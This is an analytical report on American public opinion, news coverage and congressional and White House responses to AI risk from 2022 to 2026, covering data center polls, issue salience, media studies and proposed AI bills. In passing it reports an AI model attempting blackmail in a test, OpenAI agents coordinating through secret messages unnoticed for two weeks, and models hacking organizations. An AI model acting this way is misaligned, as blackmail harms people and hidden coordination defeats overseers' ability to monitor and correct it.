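Annenberg also provides the strongest evidence that dislike of data centers is separate from worry about AI. It asked mostly the same people about both, before and after Mythos.

| Annenberg survey | Oppose new data centers in their area | Strongly oppose them | Expect AI to have a negative impact on the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | 49% | 31% | 42% |
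| June–July 2026 | 61% | 44% | 39% |

Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, far outside the margin of error. Over the same period, pessimism about AI's overall impact fell slightly, though the change could be due to chance. If a jump in AI progress had made people fear the technology, both opposition and pessimism should have risen. Opposition also rose by similar amounts among Republicans (39% to 54%) and Democrats (57% to 69%), and among people who used AI heavily and those who never used it. By contrast, concern about extinction had risen only among liberals.

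Electricity bills probably account for much of the opposition to data centers. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reported a *Politico* poll in which 37% would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell by more than a third, to 23%, if the data center added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. When the poll asked what concerned people most, higher electricity costs came first (29%), ahead of blackouts (24%) and job losses (21%).

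People had other reasons to worry about household costs in those months. The share of Americans naming inflation or the cost of living as the country's most important problem rose from 8% in February to 14% in June, according to Gallup, after the start of a war in the Middle East. Families already struggling with their bills have good reason to object to a nearby data center that might raise them, whatever they think of AI. Even so, only 38% of people in Annenberg's winter survey expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, and another 26% weren't sure.

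Gallup found even more opposition than Annenberg did. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans were against building an AI data center locally, 48% of them strongly. The totals differ partly because Annenberg let people answer "neither", which a quarter of them did in the summer.

On 3 November 2026, voters decided dozens of local ballot measures on data centers and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. These results are not clear evidence of opposition to AI itself, since people can vote for restrictions because they want lower bills, and Americans have often opposed power lines, landfills and warehouses near their homes too. The towns that voted were also unusual, because someone had cared enough to put a measure on the ballot. The results may still help campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction,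 because restricting data centers would limit the computing power available for training new models.

### Few people who fear extinction vote on it

AI has stayed a very low priority for people, however worried they are. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

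Voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it among their top two issues. About 2% of all voters held that belief and ranked AI that high, which is roughly one in 14 of the 27% who thought extinction likely. The other 4% who ranked AI in their top two must have come from the 73% who didn't think extinction likely, or about one in 18 of them. Rounding may account for the whole difference.

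Gallup's monthly question is a harder test, because it asks people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. Gallup has no separate category for AI. The closest is "advancement of computers/technology", and its share was as follows:

| Month | Share naming computers or technology |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | under 0.5% |
| December 2025 | 1% |
| January–March 2026 | under 0.5% each month |
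| April 2026 | 1% |
| May–July 2026 | under 0.5% each month |
| August 2026 | 1% |
| September 2026 | 1% |

The first two readings come from Gallup (2026) and the latest from Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. In July, fewer than six of the 1,200 people interviewed (below 0.5%) gave such an answer, although they could name more than one problem. In September, when OpenAI released Astra and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the share was 1%, compared with 30% for the government or poor leadership and 13% for the cost of living. Some people who are worried about AI may have named the economy or the government instead. But even if everyone who named unemployment that month was thinking of AI, the total would be only about 2%.

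So salience hardly reacted to Mythos, the summer's hacking incidents or the September warnings, and there is little sign of a delayed reaction. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' top priorities. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left at most about three in ten for all other issues combined.

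Politicians have little to gain from acting on a worry like this. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. But a voter who supports such standards and cares more about grocery prices will still choose whichever candidate seems better on prices. Promising the standards could win over at most the 6% or so who rank AI highly, and many of them already favor one party or want something else done about AI. Meanwhile, the companies that would have to meet the standards care a great deal about them and can spend money on lobbying and campaigns.

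In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% picked AI or data centers, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. The share picking AI or data centers was similar among Democratic staff (7%) and Republican staff (5%).

Politicians can regulate AI even when voters give it low priority, because few voters would punish them for it. The decision then depends mainly on politicians' own convictions and on who lobbies them. But a ballot measure asks voters about a single issue. Someone who ranks data centers tenth can vote against one without giving up anything on the other nine issues, so a mild but widespread dislike is enough to win.

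Salience can also change quickly when a danger stops being hypothetical. Jain compares AI with abortion. In 2022, the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Earlier polls had shown that this would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The poll on AI contains a hint of the same effect. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain describes as already the most exposed to AI. However, voters angry about the 2022 decision knew whom to blame, because abortion had divided the parties for decades. They might not know whom to blame after an AI disaster, which weakens the comparison.

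## Did news coverage of AI risk follow the same jumps and lulls?

News coverage of AI rose steeply after ChatGPT, and it often followed new events within days. But coverage continued during the lulls. The lull after GPT-5 brought many stories about an "AI bubble", the idea that investors were paying far too much for AI companies. The amount of coverage has also been a poor guide to how worried people were.

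### What counts and searches measure

The simplest way to measure attention is to count articles that contain certain words, but the result depends heavily on which words are used. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles about AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries, and its search terms include "virtual reality" and "driverless car" as well as "ChatGPT". A count using all those terms would probably show a smaller jump in late 2022 than a count of chatbot names.

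The number of articles about AI risk also grows whenever newspapers write more about AI for any reason. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI one year, 20 of them about risks, and 500 the next year, 60 of them about risks. The number of risk articles has tripled, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 20% to 12%.

Some researchers instead divide by everything the newspaper published, which mixes two trends:

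share of all news about AI risk = share of all news about AI × share of AI news about risk

The longest series of this kind comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026). Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for any of 33 AI terms together with any of 139 risk words. The share containing both rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp rise after 2022. The *Journal* also wrote much more about AI over this period, which could explain the increase even if its coverage of AI became no more fearful.

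The keyword method also catches articles in which the AI and the risk are unrelated, such as a market report that mentions AI shares and the danger of a recession. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics and checked 20 articles from each. In four topics, at most three of the 20 were about AI risk. Shen dropped those topics from later analysis, but a topic needed only five relevant articles to stay.

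Company reports show the difference between volume and share more clearly. According to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), the number of annual reports that mentioned AI risk rose about 23-fold between 2020 and 2025. The collection of reports also grew, so the share that mentioned AI risk rose only 15-fold, from 2.8% to 41.2%. The share that mentioned using AI rose from 13.8% to 45.2%, so by 2025 almost as many reports mentioned AI risk as mentioned using AI. The biggest rise in mentions of risk didn't come until 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

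Search volume is the second common measure. Google Trends scores searches for a term from 0 to 100, where 100 is the highest number in the chosen period. A rarely searched term can reach 100 as easily as a popular one, and each new record lowers the scores of earlier peaks. People also search for reasons other than worry. CoinDesk's *AI-Related Coins Slide as Google Search Shows Peak Retail Investor Interest* (2024) reported that searches for "AI" had reached a five-year high in the second week of June. AI progress did not jump that month, but Apple had just announced AI features for the iPhone.

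The third method is to read the articles and sort them by type of risk. Readers can tell whether an article is really about a danger, but they work slowly, so their samples tend to be small. Giving each article a single label also loses information, since the 12,385 articles in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* described nearly 37,000 impacts, about three each. *How Not to* (Kayser-Bril, 2024) described a failed attempt to have ChatGPT do the reading, though today's models would probably do much better.

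### Extinction in the opinion pages

A Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda*, comes closest to separating coverage of extinction from coverage of nearer dangers. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched a news archive for opinion articles from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI.

An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided these articles among themselves. They counted an article as about risk only if risk was part of its core argument. They classified 31 articles as about short-term risks, which were concrete, present problems such as racial bias in police facial recognition. They classified 11 as about long-term risks, which were hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence, and 32 as not about risk.

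The number of articles increased sharply from January 2023. Articles about short-term risks increased the most, while those about long-term risks became only modestly more common. So even in the year of the open letter and the extinction statement, ChatGPT seems to have prompted Swedish opinion writers to write mainly about problems that AI was already causing.

Some of them were writing about extinction before the prominent warnings of that spring. On 18 February 2023, almost a month before GPT-4 was released, an article in *Göteborgs-Posten* accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. It was prompted by the jump alone, before the letter, and argued that systems like ChatGPT were a small step from artificial general intelligence and so a major threat to humanity's existence.

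The long-term category is too small to show much of a trend, though. One mathematician wrote or co-wrote four of its 11 articles. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of them, but none of the computer scientists or politicians did. The count therefore depends on how often a few professors wrote articles and whether editors accepted them. The study also ends before both lulls, so it can't show whether such articles became rarer when AI seemed to slow down.

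The English-language press covered extinction more visibly. *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June 2023, just after the extinction statement. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the media of those months as flooded with doomsday scenarios, though this is a critic's impression rather than a count. In the *Wall Street Journal*, the topics Shen identified matched four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, deliberate misuse, and economic or environmental harm. None matched failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to losing control of AI. The *Journal* published stories about extinction, but apparently too few to form their own topic.

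### Headlines before and after ChatGPT

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, examined AI headlines in ten newspapers from the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany, including *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 1,409 in the six months after. Each month had more than the one before, and May 2023 had ten times as many as November 2022.

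Positive sentiment in the wording of headlines fell by 26% and negative sentiment rose by 59%, although positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. Because there were five times as many headlines, readers would have come across about eight times as much negative language as before and nearly four times as much positive language. People could therefore be right to remember 2023 for its alarming AI headlines, its hype, or both.

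Sanguinetti and Palomo also built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of headlines, such as describing AI as doing something human, containing a question, or mentioning a danger. After ChatGPT, the index rose by 61% in regional newspapers but fell by 7% in national ones. It also tended to rise in the newspapers whose coverage grew fastest, perhaps because they had few reporters who knew the subject.

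From March 2023 the index fell in both groups, although the number of headlines kept rising. This is surprising because GPT-4 and the open letter both appeared that month. One explanation is that headlines get a lower anxiety score when they name people or organizations. A headline about Elon Musk demanding a pause would score as less anxious, in that respect, than a vague question about whether machines will replace us. The index probably detects sensational writing better than it detects frightening news.

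Other studies found mostly neutral coverage. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify the tone of 24,827 English-language articles published up to November 2023. The model rated 66% neutral and 28% positive, leaving about 6% negative. But about an eighth of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, so journalists were probably less positive than these figures suggest. Articles about regulation and security were the least positive. *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’* (Roe and Perkins) found a mixture of promise and danger in 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023.

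Xian and colleagues found that coverage reacted quickly to events. Articles about companies' new technology surged in the weeks of 12 and 19 February 2023, just after Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Articles about regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May, after the heads of AI companies met at the White House. Neither surge followed one of the six jumps and lulls set out earlier. Product launches and political meetings can increase coverage even when they don't make AI look much more capable.

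Over a longer period, the tone of American coverage changed very little. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026) analyzed 14,752 articles from 14 outlets and found that their tone became slightly more negative, by about a fifth of a standard deviation over seven years. Language about the future became slightly more positive. The trend in tone didn't change significantly in the 30 days after ChatGPT's release, which fits Pew's finding that Americans were hardly more concerned in December 2022 than a year earlier. However, Paluch searched only for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so the study misses articles that mentioned ChatGPT but didn't use that phrase.

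The trend in tone worsened significantly after only one release, GPT-3 in May 2020, which few people outside the field noticed. In the following weeks, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped or restricted sales of facial recognition to American police. That seems a likelier reason for gloomy coverage, and a study of release dates can easily mistake the effects of other events for those of a release.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

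*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, found peaks in AI coverage in October 2024 and January 2025. The January peak coincided with the release of DeepSeek's model and came a month after o3. The October peak doesn't match any of the listed jumps and came just before the talk of a scaling wall. After January, coverage declined gradually until the middle of 2025. Of the headlines, 18% were positive in tone and 5% were negative.

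The lull that began with GPT-5 in August 2025 led to a peak in coverage of an AI bubble within three weeks. The Hill, Forbes, PBS and Business Insider ran articles about a bubble between 25 and 27 August, according to socialscience.international's *The AI Bubble*. Searches for "AI bubble" peaked at about the same time. They then fell to 15% of that peak, according to a Deutsche Bank analysis described in AllMind AI's *Here's one clear sign investors aren't worrying about an AI bubble*. The decline took no more than about six weeks, since the satirical site American Daily mentioned it on 5 October in *Search Interest in "AI Bubble" Collapses* (2025).

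Interest in a possible AI bubble then returned. BitcoinEthereumNews' *U.S. Google searches for AI bubble skyrockets 950%* reported that American searches reached 100 on Google's scale in the week ending 1 November and were still at 84 two weeks later. Since 100 marks the busiest week, interest was probably even higher than in August. Business reporters were still covering the subject on 13 November, when Nolan (2025) argued against the idea in *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*.

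In mid-November 2024, when journalists were writing about a scaling wall, the score for "AI bubble" was only 8. This suggests that most Americans did not notice the first lull, though people who doubt AI progress may search for other things. Even in 2025, searches for "AI bubble" were most common in the District of Columbia, followed by Washington state, Massachusetts, Maryland and New York. Many people in these places work in government, technology or finance. If news of a slowdown mainly reached them, it is not surprising that national polls found no fall in concern.

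An AI bubble is also different from a lull in AI progress, because shares can be too expensive while the technology improves quickly, as happened with internet companies in 1999. Some of the August articles questioned whether language models could ever lead to superintelligence, but many readers may have worried more about what a crash would do to their pensions.

Coverage of extinction is harder to compare with the jumps of 2026, because published counts of articles or searches for "AI extinction" or "superintelligence" are hard to find, and none seems to cover that year. Attention clearly surged after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, but view counts on X don't show whether newspapers kept writing about extinction in October.

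### Does coverage lead or follow worry?

Comparing coverage with the polls gives a confusing picture:

| Period | News coverage and searches | Concern among Americans |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | AI headlines multiply after ChatGPT | General unease almost unchanged from a year earlier (37% to 38%) |
| First half of 2023 | Headlines reach ten times their November level by May | General unease rises from 38% to 52% by August |
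| June 2024 | Searches for "AI" reach a five-year high | Extinction concern is falling, from 43% in late 2023 to 36% in late 2024 |
| February–July 2025 | AI headlines become less common | Extinction concern rises from 37% in March to 43% in June |
| August–November 2025 | "AI bubble" searches peak twice | Extinction concern is 43% before and 45% the next spring |

Coverage and worry clearly rose together only in the first half of 2023. In 2024 and 2025 they moved in opposite directions. The comparison is rough, because most of these figures cover all AI news, not just stories about risk. Still, if people worried more whenever AI was in the news more, worry would have been low in mid-2025.

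The tone of news coverage doesn't explain public worry either. Sanguinetti (2025) reviewed research on media portrayals of AI and found them mostly positive, yet about half of Americans have been more concerned than excited about AI since 2023. People may notice the few frightening stories more than the many positive ones, or they may form their views from something other than the news.

When coverage and worry rise together, the same event may have caused both. A study of British coverage in 2018, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that nearly 60% of AI articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A release like ChatGPT leads to articles but also lets people try the product, so the articles may not have caused any of the worry.

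*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff 2024) tested whether news coverage of AI led or followed public discussion, but only for 2017 to 2019. It used 5,773 *New York Times* articles and about 4.9 million public Twitter posts about AI, counted by week. In weeks when the newspaper published many more AI articles than usual (one standard deviation more), the number of posts differed from its average by only 0.1%. In weeks with unusually many posts, the number of articles was only about 1% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study found no sign that either led the other.

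This is weak evidence about worry since ChatGPT, because people who used the hashtag #AI in 2017 were mostly enthusiasts and professionals, who posted about AI for many reasons besides concern. No similar test seems to exist for the years since 2022. The existing polls are too far apart to be used for one, since a peak in coverage can fade within weeks.

Research on other subjects suggests that news coverage affects how important people think an issue is more than it affects their opinions about it. Bruinsma and colleagues cite Swedish evidence that people come to see an issue as more important when traditional news media cover it more. AI seems to be an exception in the United States. The share of *Wall Street Journal* articles that mention both AI and risk grew about 25-fold between 2016 and 2025, but hardly anyone tells Gallup that technology is the country's most important problem.

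## Did Congress and the White House respond to the same moments?

Congress has paid much more attention to AI since ChatGPT appeared, but mostly to subjects other than catastrophe. Members' talk of extinction and superintelligence came in bursts in 2023, in June 2025 and from April 2026 onward. The 2023 and 2026 bursts followed jumps in AI progress, though warnings and security incidents came at around the same time. None of the bills on catastrophic risk that came out of the bursts had become law by early December 2026.

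### Counting bills, witnesses and words

The most widely used counts come from Stanford HAI, which searches legislation for the phrase "artificial intelligence". The table combines figures from its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and the following year's edition. A dash means no exact figure is available.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills proposed in Congress | about 80 | 171 | 221 | – |
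| Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | – | 102 |
| AI laws passed by states | – | 49 | 131 | 150 |

The number of witnesses rose sevenfold in the year after ChatGPT's release, so Congress reacted quickly to the jumps of that period. But the number of bills kept growing in 2024, when there was no comparable jump until December and public fear of extinction was falling. That growth is especially notable because bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so members tend to introduce more of them in the first year, which was 2023.

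The number of witnesses fell by about a fifth between 2023 and 2025. Yearly totals don't show whether the drop came after August 2025, so they aren't enough to link it to the lull after GPT-5. The House also spent almost eight weeks of that autumn away from Washington, mostly because of a government shutdown.

Congress was becoming more interested in AI well before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cites a Bloomberg Government count of 486 pieces of legislation, committee reports and research reports for Congress that mentioned AI in the two-year Congress that ended in January 2021. That was more than triple the number in the previous Congress. The count excluded the abbreviation "AI", so it probably missed some documents. The near-tripling of proposed bills between 2022 and 2024 therefore continued an existing trend and can't all be due to ChatGPT.

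None of these counts separates AGI, superintelligence or extinction from AI in general. Stanford HAI sorts witnesses by subject, with 113 on general AI governance and 74 on national security between 2017 and 2025, but has no category for losing control of AI. Searching speeches for "superintelligence" would help for most of the period, but would give misleading results after 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The problem is small so far. *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using "AI" Despite Trump's Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that only one in 12 posts in a recent sample used the new name.

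### From a forum on doomsday to a single mention

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. That summer, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that would let a federal agency audit advanced models.

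Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held a series of private forums on AI that autumn. One, in December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was a witness. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* described three ways very advanced AI could in theory cause an existential disaster: by accident, through deliberate misuse, or by upsetting something like the nuclear balance between countries. Omaar compared the fears to earlier worries that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and swallow the Earth, but still proposed an institute, modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life, to watch for signs of AGI.

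Schumer had announced the forum series in June, so the December forum does not show that GPT-4 was still alarming senators nine months after its release. Congress plans its work months ahead, so a hearing can reflect earlier concerns.

Catastrophic risk had almost disappeared from the senators' plans by May 2024, when they published a road map for AI legislation. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* found only one mention of existential risk in the road map and its accompanying material, a note that some people at one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic.

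The count of one depends on what qualifies as a mention. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a passage in which the senators also called for assessing how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be. Even so, the subject got very little space in May, after filling a whole forum in December.

A few members of Congress continued to pursue the subject. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the largest models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney told Roll Call that the plan was unlikely to pass that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses". Some companies were also lobbying against such rules. IBM, which had spent $5.6 million the year before on lobbying about AI and other matters, urged lawmakers not to require licenses.

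AI progress doesn't explain this change of subject well. Between December 2023 and May 2024, there was no talk of a scaling wall, and members of Congress were introducing more AI bills than ever. The shift away from catastrophe looks more like the decline in public concern about extinction, which also began before anyone was writing about a slowdown.

### Superintelligence at a hearing about China

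Superintelligence came up again in Congress on 25 June 2025, at a hearing on competition with China held by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of what he called a rogue AI army that had escaped human control. He was also working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another of "humanity against time", because people might lose control of superintelligence whoever built it.

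Other members of Congress raised the same theme. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes Dusty Johnson, a Republican, as saying that what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of" many of them. The article compares the mood with that of spring 2023 and suggests that it might last longer this time.

In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger thezvi was less impressed, because most of the hearing was about beating China. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of a superintelligent system, but she asked it after two other questions and left no time for an answer.

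The hearing did not follow the release of a new model. Members mentioned a test in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. They also talked a lot about DeepSeek, whose model had come out five months earlier, so the hearing may partly have been a late reaction to that jump. But the committee treated DeepSeek mainly as a sign that China was catching up. Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman introduced a bill that day to stop the government from using Chinese AI.

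This makes it harder to say what it would mean for politicians to follow AI progress. A startling new model may make a voter more worried about AI, but it may lead a member of Congress to conclude that the country has to build a better one quickly. That member would then pay more attention to AI while supporting fewer restrictions on it.

Six days after the hearing, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large spending bill. The technology industry had lobbied hard for the moratorium. Transformer reported that one Meta-funded group was spending at least a million dollars on advertisements for it. Republicans such as Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Rand Paul opposed it, as did Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders.

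The vote is weak evidence that senators were worried about catastrophe. They could have rejected the moratorium because they cared about child safety or the powers of the states, and rejecting it created no new rules. The vote does show that the industry could lose badly in Congress when few voters were thinking about AI.

### Mythos, the hacking incidents and a proposed ban

Congress reacted to Mythos within weeks. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House roundtable on 16 April at which many members worried openly about the model's apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, didn't think AI would kill everyone but wanted the government to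 fund safety research. In May, 35 members of Congress signed a letter in response to Mythos.

Even at that roundtable, members raised many concerns besides destruction, including AI-generated pornography, federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots, AI in the war with Iran, and data centers' energy use.

The summer's hacking incidents led to more specific demands. In a 10 August letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), members of Congress asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They cited hacks of other organizations by models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter came before both Astra and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so neither could have prompted it.

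The plan to ban superintelligence also came out of the incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated through secret messages and how the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar announced the plan on the day that OpenAI released Astra, but they must have been working on it before then. They unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

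Coxon's warning did more to bring in members who were not already campaigning on the issue. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that sources told Semafor the warning was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that the warnings also revived older proposals, including one by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems. Senator John Kennedy was also preparing a kill switch bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

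None of this led to a vote before the election. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Johnson argued that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would end the country's lead over China. A week after Coxon's resignation, several senators said that Republicans had barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed safeguards.

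By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). One would expect this if members of Congress were thinking about votes, since most voters ranked AI very low and household bills high.

The proposals continued after September, though. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major plans that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

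| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

Trahan's bill became more acceptable to supporters of regulation over those months. The September version would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. This suggests the warnings had an effect for at least ten weeks. There was no lull in that period, so the change can't show what would happen during one.

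### How many members take AGI seriously?

Bill counts are a poor guide to what most members of Congress believe, so two people have used language models to analyze members' public statements. For *What Washington Says About AGI* (January 2026), zroe1 had Claude search the web for each member's statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they feared for humanity, and how far competition with China shaped their views.

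About 20 members, or 4% of Congress, seemed to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 others. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to take AGI seriously, although most of those with the greatest fear for humanity were Democrats. Seven of the 21 members named as taking AGI seriously were concerned mainly or only with the race against China, and six of those seven were Republicans.

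The method is cheap, at about $300 for the whole Congress, but the results are rough. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but considered the scores noisy. Some of the evidence is also weak. One member was listed for saying that AI would probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which many people who doubt AGI would also say. Members who worry in private, or who say little about AI, don't appear.

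A similar tally in November produced much higher figures. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress, 30% of the total, who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude again did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators' grades but fewer of the House members'.

Much of the difference between 4% and 30% probably comes from the change in question, because a member can worry about catastrophic risks such as AI-designed viruses without believing that AGI is close. The election also changed the membership. But the difference is large, and Mythos, the hacking incidents and Coxon's warning all came between the two tallies, so part of the increase in concern is probably real.

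Neither tally would be much use for detecting a fall in concern, because politicians rarely withdraw a warning. The number who have ever given one can rise but hardly ever drops, even if most of them have stopped thinking about the subject.

### The White House changed its tone more than its policy

The largest change in White House policy on AI followed an election. President Biden issued an order on safe AI development in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, just as o3 and DeepSeek were making AI look much more capable. According to Stanford HAI, Trump issued three more orders alongside an AI strategy that July. In December 2025, he issued another directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. GPT-5's disappointing debut came between the July and December orders and had no visible effect on the direction of policy.

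On 14 September 2026, six days after Coxon resigned, Trump wrote on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "hoax". Solender linked to the full post, in which Trump also complained that the industry's leaders were asking for rules that would bankrupt them. In another post that day, quoted by Roll Call, the president wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump's position then seemed to change quickly:

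- 29 September. Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.
- 4 October. Trump announced a task force on AI under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).
- Early November. "I don't mind guardrails," Trump said, provided that they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).
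- 19 November. Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).
- 3 December. The White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

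The White House's position changed less than the words "hoax" and "guardrails" suggest. Trump opposed strict binding rules in September and still did in November. The administration had also begun work on testing before the hoax post. LaCasse reported that in August the administration had shared details of a voluntary security framework with several technology companies. Hawley said in September that it was already doing some informal evaluation of AI.

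A new jump in capability can't easily explain why Trump's tone changed in two weeks, because Astra and the Navier–Stokes solution both came before the hoax post. He may have been reacting to polls that showed widespread worry, with an election seven weeks away. The companies also had reasons to want an agreement, as OpenAI had been asking Congress for national safety rules since at least 9 September. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to both public worry and the companies without accepting regulation. However, there is no direct evidence of what changed his mind.

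### What politicians were reacting to

The table sets the main events in Congress against the latest jump and whatever else was in the news.

| Event | Most recent jump | Other recent news |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's hearing, May 2023 | GPT-4, two months earlier | The open letter calling for a pause |
| Senate road map, May 2024 | GPT-4, 14 months earlier | Few prominent warnings |
| Hearing on China, June 2025 | DeepSeek, five months earlier | Claude's blackmail test |
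| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, September 2025 | None since DeepSeek | Lawsuits over AI companions |
| House roundtable, April 2026 | Mythos, that spring | War with Iran |
| Letter asking for hearings, August 2026 | Mythos, that spring | AI models hacking companies |
| Plan to ban superintelligence, September 2026 | Astra, the same day | AI models hacking companies |

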